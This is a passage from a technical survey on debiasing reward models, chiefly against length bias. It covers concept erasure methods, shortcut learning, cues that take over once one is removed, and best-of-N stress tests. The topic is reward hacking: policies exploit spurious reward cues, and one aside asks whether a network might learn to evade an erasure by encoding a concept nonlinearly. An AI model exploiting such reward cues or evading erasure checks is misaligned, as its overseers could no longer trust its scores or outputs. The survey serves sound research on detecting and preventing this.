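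LEACE's advantage over INLP is larger. Belrose and colleagues used both methods to erase part-of-speech information from a layer of BERT. LEACE removed 17 of the 768 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by guessing the most common class.

Belrose and colleagues also erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting occupation fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between the shares of women and men whose occupation the classifier predicted correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the occupation classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about 65% of the improvement.

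The theorem allows this because it concerns the averages over all women and all men. Among nurses alone, or surgeons alone, the averages can still differ, and a refitted classifier can use the difference. In a reward model, prompts correspond to occupations. In the earlier example of two factual answers and two essays, score and length had zero correlation across all four responses, although the longer answer to each prompt scored higher. If an entry of h took those values and no other entry covaried with length, LEACE would leave that entry's relation to length intact. A developer can reduce the problem by subtracting each prompt's average from both h and the length before computing the covariances. Even then, a preference for long answers on some prompts can cancel a preference for short ones on others.

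### How much data the guarantee needs

The theorem is exact for the distribution that supplies the averages. In practice the developer estimates those averages from a sample, and the averages for new responses will differ slightly. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) measured the consequences in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*. They took activations from three language models instructed to show or avoid traits such as sycophancy and humour. For each trait they fitted the erasure on 120 examples, trained a new linear probe on 40 others and tested the probe on a further 40.

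Before erasure, the probes averaged 89.3% balanced accuracy, where 50% is chance. They still averaged 66.3% after LEACE and 66.9% after INLP had removed 20 directions. Removing random directions had almost no effect, so LEACE and INLP did remove information about the traits, but far from all of it.

With 60 examples in each group, the estimated difference between the group averages is typically off by 0.18 standard deviations in each entry. Across the thousands of entries in a representation, these errors leave plenty of linear information about the cue for a new probe to use. Fein and colleagues computed most of their directions from about 500 examples per dataset, so their edits are also likely to leave some of this information in new responses. A developer should therefore test an erasure on prompts that were not used to fit it, even when a theorem guarantees the result on the fitting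 data.

### Equal averages with different spreads

More data would not help LEACE remove a cue that affects only the spread of an entry. Suppose half the responses have the cue, and one entry of h is normally distributed with mean 0 and has variance 4 in those responses and 1 in the rest. The means are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing. A logistic regression probe learns a weight of zero and gives every response a 50% probability of having the cue.

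A nonlinear probe does better. The rule "absolute value above 1.36 means the cue is present" is right about 66% of the time, correctly classifying 83% of the responses without the cue and 50% of those with it. Even the linear rule "above 1.36" is right 58% of the time. The linear rule's result doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers convex losses, not accuracy.

The difference in spread can affect a reward model with a linear head. If the head gives this entry positive weight, the entry adds the same average reward to responses with and without the cue, but most of the highest values belong to responses with the cue. About 98% of responses with a value above 3 have the cue. Best-of-N selects high-scoring responses, so it can favour the cue even though the cue doesn't change the average reward.

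### Why later layers can rebuild a cue

If the cue is erased in an earlier layer, the next layer can make the hidden information linearly detectable again. Neural networks commonly use the function max(x, 0), and adding max(x, 0) to max(−x, 0) gives the absolute value of x. In the example, the average absolute value is 0.8 without the cue and 1.6 with it, so a linear probe could detect the cue one layer after every linear probe had failed.

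Attention may also restore an erased cue. The reward head uses the activations at the last token, but attention layers add information to them from earlier tokens. Erasing length from the last token's activations in one layer therefore doesn't prevent a later layer from recovering it from other tokens. Length may be especially easy to recover because many language models supply information about token positions again in every attention layer.

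Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time. Erasing it before layer 8 barely hurt word prediction, and erasing it at layer 11 hurt most, although linear probes predict parts of speech best in earlier layers. Later layers may rebuild what an early edit removes, or BERT may not use this information until late. With INLP, the damage peaked at layer 6, but INLP deletes so many dimensions that the damage may have little to do with parts of speech.

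To prevent rebuilding, they erase the concept at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. The obvious approach is to compute a LEACE edit for each layer of the original network and then switch them all on. It can fail because the edit at the first layer changes the activations that reach the second, so the averages used to fit the second edit no longer apply. Concept scrubbing instead fits the edits in order:

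1. Run the data to the first layer and fit LEACE on its activations.
2. Apply that edit and pass the edited activations on to the next layer.
3. Fit LEACE on what arrives there, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

Each edit is then fitted to the activations it will receive, so each layer's input satisfies the linear condition on the fitting data. The layer can still turn nonlinear traces of the cue into linear ones in its output, and the next edit must remove these.

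Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from seven language models, using about four million tokens to fit the edits. They measured how many bits each model needed per byte of text, so lower is better. LLaMA-7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE, but stayed at 0.69 when they removed the same number of random directions instead. With SAL, an older linear method that ignores correlations between features, it rose to 3.24, mostly because SAL did unnecessary damage. Even with LEACE, Pythia-6.9B rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting tokens by their frequencies alone.

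These models need part-of-speech information, so some loss was inevitable. Scrubbing length from a reward model could likewise weaken its ability to check word limits. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts, and they leave open whether a network trained with scrubbing in place would learn to evade it by encoding the concept nonlinearly.

### Erasing nonlinear information

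Nonlinear methods aim to make the whole distribution of representations the same with and without the cue. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) do this with a projection. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for a subspace in which the two groups look alike according to the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 0 − 2 × average similarity between the groups.

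With a Gaussian measure of similarity, this is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The developer chooses how many dimensions to keep. In practice the search handles strong linear signals poorly, so the better version applies a form of LEACE first.

On the biographies, a nonlinear classifier predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy before erasure, against a chance level of 53.5%. When LEOPARD kept 150 dimensions, a new nonlinear classifier reached only 55.9%, but accuracy on occupations fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping only 50 dimensions lowered both figures to 54.1%. Removing most of the nonlinear information therefore reduced accuracy far more than LEACE had, which lost only 2 points on a similar test. Because a projection can only keep or delete a direction, LEOPARD would have to delete the entire entry in the example with unequal spreads, along with anything useful in it.

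*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes Obliviator, a method that can reshape the representation as well as delete parts of it. Obliviator trains a small network to minimize the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of dependence that adds up the squared covariances between smooth functions of the representation and functions of the label. In the example with unequal spreads, the square of the entry is a function that would reveal the dependence. After each round of training, Obliviator selects functions of the new representation that retain other information but have no covariance with the label, and starts the next round from those.

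Akbari and colleagues tested for recovery more thoroughly than the other erasure papers here. They trained ten probes each time, three small neural networks and seven support vector machines, and reported the highest accuracy. Obliviator brought even the best probe close to chance. The variety of probes mattered when they tested a simplified baseline, which used a single, deeper network and no repeated rounds. The neural probes were at chance on its output, while a support vector machine reached about 80%. The neural probes did equally well once the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, so the information had been present before and the neural probes had failed to learn it.

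The damage from erasing a concept depended heavily on how strongly the concept was correlated with the information worth keeping. Akbari and colleagues tested this on tweets written in African-American English or Standard American English and labeled happy or sad. They varied how strongly dialect correlated with sentiment, then erased dialect until probes could predict it with only 55% accuracy.

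| Happy tweets in African-American English (sad tweets: the reverse) | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

When dialect and sentiment were unrelated, the loss from erasure was less than a point, but in the most skewed data it was almost 15 points. Length and quality are correlated in most preference data, so a developer should expect losses closer to those in the lower rows than to the one in the first. Obliviator can preserve more information if it also receives labels for what to keep. For a reward model, the obvious labels are the annotators' preferences, but those contain the length bias that the developer wants to remove.

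Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to limit such losses by making many small changes. They train a nonlinear probe and shift each representation in the direction that weakens the probe's prediction, but only along directions in which similar natural representations vary. They retrain the probe every eight rounds to find what remains of the cue. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the largest differences in covariance between the groups, which would address the example with unequal spreads.

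A comparison of erasure methods covered 13 language models and three concepts (gender, sycophancy and safety), or 39 cases in all. For each concept, the edit had to preserve one other property, such as occupation for gender, with accuracy on it falling by at most 3 points. Averaged over the cases within that limit, a new nonlinear probe beat chance by 18.6 points after LEACE and by 13.8 after INLP. After MANCE++, 37 cases were within the limit, and the probe had no average advantage over chance in them. MANCE++ reached chance in 32 of those 37 cases, while Obliviator did so in 13 of 39.

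This is the best combination of erasure and preservation among these methods, but the evidence for it is weaker than the zero makes it look. The test probe was a small neural network, the same general kind that MANCE trains against, and Akbari and colleagues had seen such probes fail where a support vector machine succeeded. The measure of damage covers only one chosen property per concept. Avitan and colleagues describe their results as measurements under a fixed test, not guarantees.

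Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear probe from detecting a concept without damaging the representation, unless the developer knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a network could encode the concept like an encrypted message, which is present but infeasible to read without the key.

### Testing linear removal in reward models

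All the evidence for reward models comes from linear methods. The retrained classifiers of Fein and colleagues amount to one round of INLP on the last layer. Besides length and hedging, Fein and colleagues tested the position of the chosen answer in a list of options, writing style, and whether a model was agreeing with a user who was wrong or one who was right. The table gives the range of AUCs across the five models.

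| Cue | First classifier | New classifier after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position in a list | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Writing style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with wrong or right users | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

The highest AUC for length after removal was 0.770, for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this model encodes length along several directions. It may, but a developer wouldn't have to remove several. Removing one direction, the difference between the averages, is enough for any cue with two values, including the wordy and concise answers in this test. It would also have been enough in the two-entry example, where INLP left a usable signal too. The 0.770 shows that INLP's first projection missed part of the difference between the averages. A difference-of-means edit would have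 removed all of that difference on the data used to fit the edit.

Fein and colleagues class length, hedging and position as simple biases that a linear edit can fix, and style and agreement as complex ones that it can't. The AUCs only partly support this division, because position and style showed similar drops despite being in different classes. The AUC for position fell from 0.642 to 0.516 in Skywork-Llama-8B, and the AUC for style fell from 0.659 to 0.536 in AllenAI-Llama-8B.

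Agreement differs from the other cues because no model separated the two kinds cleanly even before removal. After removal, the AUC in AllenAI-Llama-8B was 0.378, well below chance. Fein and colleagues suggest that this reflects redundant encoding, but it could also be an artefact of the test. If a projection makes the two kinds' averages equal over a whole dataset, any difference that remains in the training part must be reversed in the test part, so a new classifier will tend to guess wrong.

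The main weakness is that they used a linear test to check a linear removal. The entry with unequal spreads would have an AUC of exactly 0.5 in such a test. The language models that Avitan and colleagues studied retained much nonlinear information after LEACE, and reward models built from similar networks could too. If only a linear head follows the edit, linear probes are the right test for its average reward, though not for its highest rewards. If other layers follow, or if someone will retrain them, the developer also needs more than one kind of nonlinear probe.

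A statement of LEACE's guarantee should therefore specify the data, the layer and the class of probes. For responses distributed like those used to fit the edit, no linear probe of the edited layer has a lower expected convex loss than a constant guess. As training against the reward moves a policy's responses away from the fitting data, averages that the edit made equal can separate again, and the reward can once more depend on the cue.

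## Checking whether another cue takes over

Removing length from a reward model's scores, or even from its representation, doesn't show what the model rewards instead. Other cues in the preference data also predict what annotators choose, and confidence or formatting may partly replace length. Researchers studying image classifiers encountered this problem first, and their experiments are cleaner because they can plant the cues themselves.

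### Shortcut learning and the Whac-A-Mole experiments

*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails in harder conditions. A reward model that judges answers by their length has learned a shortcut. Several studies in this survey found that larger language models relied on shortcuts more than smaller ones, so increasing a model's size doesn't seem to prevent the problem.

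Researchers had designed and tested most countermeasures on datasets with a single known shortcut. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars, a dataset with two. Each of its 8,000 training images shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object beside it. The classifier has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of urban cars appear against an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% appear next to an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars follow the same pattern with forest roads and cows. Both cues do not match the car's class in only about 20 images (0.25%).

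The test images are balanced, so neither cue helps. For each cue, Li and colleagues measured how far accuracy drops, compared with ordinary images, when only that cue disagrees with the car. They found that many methods reduced the drop for one cue but increased it for the other. Alavi (2026) repeated part of the comparison in *Peel, Don't Whack*, including a method called Just Train Twice, which trains a second classifier with extra weight on the images that the first got wrong. This method eliminated the drop for backgrounds but increased the drop for objects to 16.4 points. Accuracy on the hardest group of images still rose from 20.0% to 71.2%, so a tester who looked only at that group would have seen a clear success.

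Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had deliberately added. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered the overall accuracy of ResNet-50, a common classifier, from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. Training on images with altered textures, which is meant to reduce reliance on texture, increased the gain on cartons to 52 points but reduced the overall drop from 26.7 to 17.3 points. Whether this training made the classifier rely more on the watermark therefore depends on which measure is used.

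### When a gap widens but the weight does not

A wider gap for objects does not have to mean that the classifier gives objects more weight. Alavi analyses a linear classifier in which each feature casts a vote. The shortcuts are independent of one another once the label is known, as they are in UrbanCars. Training on images with random backgrounds then removes the background's vote and leaves the other votes in the same proportions. The classifier is right about an image if

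vote of the real feature + votes of shortcuts that agree with the label − votes of shortcuts that disagree > 0.

Suppose the car's body has a vote of 2, the background 3 and the object 2.5.

| Cues that disagree with the car | Total before | Total after removing the background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Background | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Object | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | −3.5 | −0.5 |

After the change, the classifier fails on cars next to an unusual object. The object's vote is still 2.5, but the background's vote no longer outweighs it on these images. The lowest total has improved, and Alavi proves that in this model removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst group.

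The same pattern appears in photographs of birds with two planted shortcuts, the background and a stock-photo watermark. Training with random backgrounds raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomizing both cues raised accuracy on the worst group to 98.2%. The losses can be much larger when there are more shortcuts. With eight shortcuts planted in pictures of cats and dogs, randomizing four of them lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

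Reward models can lose support in the same way. Suppose a correct answer beats a more confident wrong one partly because it is longer. Once length stops counting, the wrong answer may win, even if the credit for confidence hasn't changed. So lower accuracy on pairs where the wrong answer sounds more confident may not mean that the model rewards confidence more than before. To check, the tester can score two versions of one answer that differ only in confidence, and compare the difference in score before and after debiasing. Because debiasing can also change the scale of all the scores, it helps to divide that difference by the typical difference between a correct and an incorrect answer.

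Differences in score also reveal cues that don't show up in rankings. When a classifier had eight redundant shortcuts, changing one rarely changed its answer, because the other seven outweighed it. A search for changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a search for changes in the size of the classifier's output found all eight.

### What retraining the last layer recovers

In 2022, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced deep feature reweighting, which freezes a trained network and retrains only its last layer on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Alavi reran it on three standard datasets: Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut; UrbanCars; and CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and the shortcut is gender. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

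| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 89.9% |

Retraining only the last layer leaves the rest of the network frozen, so every shortcut is as decodable as before. The network had already learned the features it needed, but the old last layer gave them too little weight. Orgad and colleagues ran the reverse test, retraining the last layer on biased data, and the bias came back.

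This remedy depends on the network having already learned the useful features. On the bird photographs with two shortcuts, retraining the last layer of a pretrained network brought accuracy on the worst group to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. On cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts, Alavi had trained the network from scratch, and the same procedure reached only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for full retraining. The shortcuts had appeared so early and so often in training that the network never properly learned to tell cats from dogs.

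Pretraining isn't always enough, though. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) applied last-layer retraining to BERT. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8% on a dataset of toxic comments, but fell from 62.1% to 37.9% on natural language inference, probably because the shortcuts there are syntactic patterns that a new linear layer can't reweight separately.

Recent reward models start from large pretrained language models, so they are more likely to resemble the successful cases. The older DeBERTa reward model looks more like the network trained from scratch. Without its preference for length, it could not recognize correct answers to math problems, so its features would probably be of little use to a new head.

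### How much weight a remaining cue gains

The shortcuts in UrbanCars are independent once the type of car is known, but cues in preference data usually aren't. For example, long answers may also tend to sound confident or contain lists. When a developer retrains a model without one of these cues, the weights on the others change.

Suppose that the preference for an answer is

0.5 × length + 0.2 × confidence + other things,

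where both cues have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.6, and the other things are unrelated to either. If a developer fits a new model by least squares and leaves out length, the weight on confidence becomes

0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5.

Confident answers tend to be long, so the weight on confidence now includes part of the effect of length, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. If the correlation between confidence and length were −0.6, the new weight would be −0.1, and the model would penalize confidence. Reward models train on comparisons with a different loss, so the figures would differ, but the mechanism is the same.

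When several features remain, each gains the removed weight multiplied by its own coefficient in a regression that predicts length from all of them. Not all of the gain is harmful. Suppose the amount of information in an answer has a correlation of 0.3 with length and 0 with confidence. Its weight then rises by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and confidence still gains 0.3. How the removed weight is divided between quality and other spurious cues depends on which features vary with length in the data.

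Every text has a length, so developers can't remove this cue completely, but some interventions come close. A developer can train on answers rewritten to random lengths while keeping the annotators' original choices, or erase length from the model's representation and refit the reward head on what remains.

Editing a finished reward model, by contrast, can remove one cue without changing the weights of the others. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this holds on the audit data if the edit regresses the reward on a whole list of cues and then subtracts the fitted contribution of one, which sets that cue's weight to zero. In the example, subtracting 0.5 × length leaves the weight of confidence at 0.2. Fitting a straight line to length alone instead gives a slope of 0.62, which includes part of the effect of confidence, so subtracting that line overcorrects for length.

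| Reward | Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Covariance with length | Covariance with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Retrained without length | 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Edited, both cues in the regression | 0 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Edited, length alone in the regression | −0.12 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.13 |

Retraining more than doubles the weight on confidence, yet the covariance between confidence and the reward, shown in the last column, stays at 0.50. A tester who tracks only this covariance would miss the change, but comparing confident and plain answers of the same length would reveal it.

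### Drawing up the list of cues

These checks only work for cues the tester has thought of. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that the usual evaluations show that a model avoids certain known shortcuts, but not that it uses meaningful features instead.

When length is removed, the cues that were most strongly correlated with it in the preference data will probably gain the most influence. The tester can therefore start by measuring cues that are easy to name, such as formatting, hedging, confidence, flattery and jargon, and ranking them by how well they predict length. This doesn't cover cues that nobody has named, like the watermark in ImageNet.

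Ravuru and Srivastava search the data for such cues. Their method, UNMASK, gives a language model batches of unlabeled examples and prompts it for surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A second language model checks the code. UNMASK then runs every pattern on the whole dataset, keeps those that are significantly associated with a label, and retests them on held-out data. On the toxic comments, where annotators had marked mentions of eight identity groups, UNMASK recovered all the groups except "male" and "female" without access to those marks.

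They also ran the search on RewardBench 2, using "chosen" and "rejected" as the labels. Each odds ratio in the table is the odds of the stated outcome when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Significant patterns | Example | Outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Safety | 61 | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 |
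| Mathematics | 4 | An offer to solve the problem "step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | 3 | Markdown section headers | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties | 195 | Response much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |
| Precise instruction following | 0 | – | – | – |

The list is useful but needs sorting. Apologies predict the chosen answer on safety prompts because the right answer there is often a refusal, and refusals tend to include an apology. One of the patterns for ties is the name of a Harry Potter house, which reflects the benchmark's questions and is unlikely to be a general bias. The empty row might mean that this part has no surface cues, or only that the language model proposed the wrong 95 candidates. This method can't find cues that are hard to express as a simple rule, such as a condescending tone or a preference for certain topics.

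More importantly, Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test a reward model on these patterns, so their results show which cues are in a benchmark but not whether a model relies on them. In earlier tests of natural language inference classifiers, they edited ten confirmed patterns out of the text and found that BERT's predictions depended on nine and RoBERTa's on only six. The pattern with the highest odds ratio affected neither model. A developer who runs the search on preference data would then need to make the same kind of edits and check whether the reward model's scores change.

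In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to compare two responses to the same prompt, one that the reward model scores high and one that it scores low, and to describe behaviours that might explain the difference. To test each explanation, another language model rewrites both responses. It adds the behaviour to the low-scoring response, which should raise the score, and removes it from the high-scoring response, which should lower the score.

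Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the explanations passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% for explanations by GPT-4o. The tests are lenient, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If the rewrites moved the scores at random, about a quarter of the explanations would pass. The filter is still useful, since most of the explanations sounded plausible and more than half failed.

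To look for biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs of responses and kept only explanations that passed both tests and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human preference. For RM-Mistral-7B, this produced six candidates:

- padding an answer with repetition
- using polished or prestigious language
- repeating details from the user's message
- adding neighbouring topics that the user didn't ask about
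- wording advice more assertively
- attaching precise figures for uncertainty

The last two would be easy to miss with a single measure of confidence. Changing "can expect" to "should expect" makes an answer more assertive, while adding "roughly 80–90% confidence" makes it more guarded. If a reward model scores both changes higher, their effects may cancel out on a scale from hedged to confident.

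Fifty pairs are too few to reveal rare cues. Requiring the model to disagree with people also excludes pairs where both favoured the worse answer for the same bad reason. This is a serious omission, because reward models learned to favour length from preferences that also favoured it. Dropping the requirement would include these pairs, but someone would then need another way to decide which behaviours are legitimate.

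He and colleagues then retrained the reward models on pairs whose rejected answers they had rewritten to contain these behaviours. On RewardHackBench, which covers five kinds of reward hacking, RM-Mistral-7B improved from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data gave 76.2%, so about 70% of the gain did not depend on the discovered cues.

A developer checking whether another cue has taken over should compare the debiased model with one retrained on ordinary data, as well as with the original, because retraining alone can lower a score. A Skywork reward model's score on the sycophancy part of the benchmark fell from 79.5% to 77.1% after debiasing, which could indicate a replacement cue, but it fell to 76.2% after retraining on ordinary data, so the targeted pairs probably didn't cause the drop.

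### From fixed images to a policy's responses

The comparison with image classifiers is limited because testers show a classifier the same images before and after debiasing, while a policy trained against a reward model writes new responses adapted to that model. Which cues the policy exploits depends partly on how those cues occur together in its own writing.

The formula for the optimal policy makes this precise in a simple case. Suppose that, among the starting policy's responses to a prompt, length and confidence are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward is linear. Training then changes average confidence by

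(weight on confidence + correlation × weight on length) / β,

where the correlation is the one in the policy's responses, not in the preference data. With β = 1, the three rewards from the earlier example have these effects on confidence, in standard deviations:

| Correlation in the policy's responses | Original reward | Retrained without length | Length edited out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
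| 0 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| −0.6 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

Retraining the reward model without length gives confidence more weight. If length and confidence are as correlated in the policy's responses as in the preference data, this does not make the policy more confident than the original reward would have, because the policy no longer becomes more confident as a by-product of writing longer answers. If they are less correlated in the policy's responses, the extra weight does make the policy more confident.

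Editing length out of the reward carries a different risk, because it can raise a policy's confidence without changing the reward's weight on confidence. Some policies may hedge more in longer answers. For such a policy, the original reward's pressure to write longer answers also kept confidence down, and editing out length removes that pressure. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy with a length penalty, its responses became shorter and more confident, even though the penalty cannot have changed the credit for confidence between answers of equal length.

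To anticipate either effect, the tester can measure how the listed cues correlate in the policy's own responses to each prompt, as well as in the preference data. The two searches for unnamed cues also miss any cue that is absent from the responses they examine, so the tester should repeat both on the responses that the debiased reward model ends up favouring.

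## Stress test 1: selecting the best of many responses

Controlled pairs and probes test a debiased reward model on responses that the tester supplies. In best-of-N, the policy generates N responses to each prompt, and the one with the highest reward model score is selected. The tester then measures the length, accuracy and other properties of the selected responses.

Selecting the best of many responses takes less compute than any other test under optimization pressure, because nobody has to train a policy. The tester samples candidates from the policy once and scores them with both the original and the debiased reward model, so any difference between the models' picks comes from the reward alone. For a head edit or a score correction, the second scoring takes almost no compute, because the tester can reuse the stored activations or scores.

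Accuracy on fixed pairs only partly predicts how well a reward model works in use. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N performance and 0.61 with performance after policy training.

### Setting the strength

The tester sets the pressure by choosing N. To compare it with the pressure from policy training, rank all the possible responses to a prompt by reward, and let u be the share that score no higher than a given one. For a single random response, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of N responses falls below u with probability u^N, so best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence from the starting policy is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses:

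KL = ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · log(N·u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N − 1)/N.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this expression is only an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. The derivation gives every response its own rank, but a language model can write the same response twice. In the paper's counterexample, a model gives each of two possible answers half the time. Best-of-N can at most pick the better answer every time, a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), but the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when each individual response is improbable, so it suits paragraphs of text but not one-word answers. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at N = 64 is at most about 0.008 nats.

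| N | Divergence bound (nats) | Highest possible win rate | Expected top score (standard deviations above average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 94.1% | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 98.5% | 2.34 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 99.6% | 2.83 |

The win rate is how often the selected response scores higher than a single new response from the same policy. Beirami and colleagues show that it cannot exceed N/(N + 1). The last column assumes the scores for a prompt are normally distributed. Going from 64 to 256 responses takes four times the compute and raises the top score by only half a standard deviation.

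For large N, the bound is close to log N − 1, so a training run that ends D nats from the starting policy corresponds to best-of-N with N of about e^(D+1). At 10 nats, that is about 60,000 responses per prompt, so best-of-N is a practical substitute only for training that stays close to the starting policy.

The direction of the divergence matters for this comparison. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also bounds several other measures, including the divergence with the two policies swapped, which averages over the starting policy's responses. That bound is N − 1 − log N, or 58.8 nats at N = 64. It is much larger because best-of-N almost never selects the low-scoring responses that the starting policy often generates. The penalty in policy training uses the original direction, so that is the one to compare.

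### A correction that passes the pooled test

Fein and colleagues used best-of-64 to test the LOESS calibration, which adjusts each score by subtracting the value expected for a response of that length. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, wrote 64 responses to each of 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended instructions. They fitted the calibration on 293 prompts and tested it on the other 512 with five reward models. They repeated this on the GSM8K mathematics problems, fitting on 512 and testing on 807. They also tested their own method, which projects a length direction out of the last layer, on the same candidates.

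In this test, the mean absolute pooled correlation on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037. The table instead gives the correlation within prompts, computed among the 64 responses to each prompt and then averaged over prompts.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval: original | AlpacaEval: LOESS | AlpacaEval: projection | GSM8K: original | GSM8K: LOESS | GSM8K: projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.297 | 0.015 | −0.005 |
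| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 0.030 | 0.146 | 0.001 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 0.022 | 0.112 | −0.007 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | −0.005 | 0.134 | −0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | −0.024 | 0.074 | −0.013 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |

On AlpacaEval, four reward models favoured shorter answers after the calibration, and three of them had correlations further from zero than before. On GSM8K, all five favoured longer answers. The mean absolute correlation there rose only from 0.076 to 0.096 because DeBERTa improved greatly. For the four newer models, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12.

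These shifts are too large to be sampling error. If scores were unrelated to length, the correlation across 64 responses to one prompt would typically differ from zero by about 0.13, but the average over 512 prompts would typically differ from zero by less than 0.01.

Opposite preferences on different prompts could still cancel out in the averages. To test for this, the tester can check whether the correlations for single prompts vary by more than the 0.13 expected from chance.

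### Why pooling hides the dependence

Length varies both because some prompts call for longer answers and because answers to the same prompt differ. Let k be the share of the variance in length that lies between prompts. A straight line fitted to all the responses then has the slope

pooled slope = (1 − k) × within-prompt slope + k × between-prompt slope,

where the between-prompt slope relates each prompt's average score to its average length. Subtracting this line from the scores leaves, within each prompt, a slope of

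k × (within-prompt slope − between-prompt slope).

The same thing happens with LOESS, although it fits a curve instead of a line. Suppose that k is 0.5 and that for every 100 tokens the reward rises by 0.1 within prompts and by 0.5 between them. The pooled slope is 0.3. After the correction, the pooled slope is exactly zero, but the slope is −0.2 within prompts and 0.2 between them. Within prompts, a mild preference for longer answers has become a preference for shorter ones that is twice as strong, and the pooled test does not detect it.

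The between-prompt slope does not affect which response best-of-N selects, and preference data do not determine the slope. The calibration therefore adjusts comparisons between responses to the same prompt by an amount that depends partly on an arbitrary slope. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a version of the linear correction that first subtracts each prompt's average, which removes the between-prompt slope from the calculation.

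The signs in the table fit this explanation. On GSM8K, a small model probably writes longer answers to harder math problems and gets more of them wrong. That would make the between-prompt slope negative and push the corrected within-prompt slope up. A positive between-prompt slope on AlpacaEval would push the corrected slope down.

Pooling can also make a useful edit look harmful. When Fein and colleagues applied a length projection to AllenAI-Llama-8B, the pooled rank correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 rose from 0.369 to 0.441. But the same method brought the model's within-prompt correlations closer to zero on AlpacaEval and GSM8K.

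### What a small correlation selects

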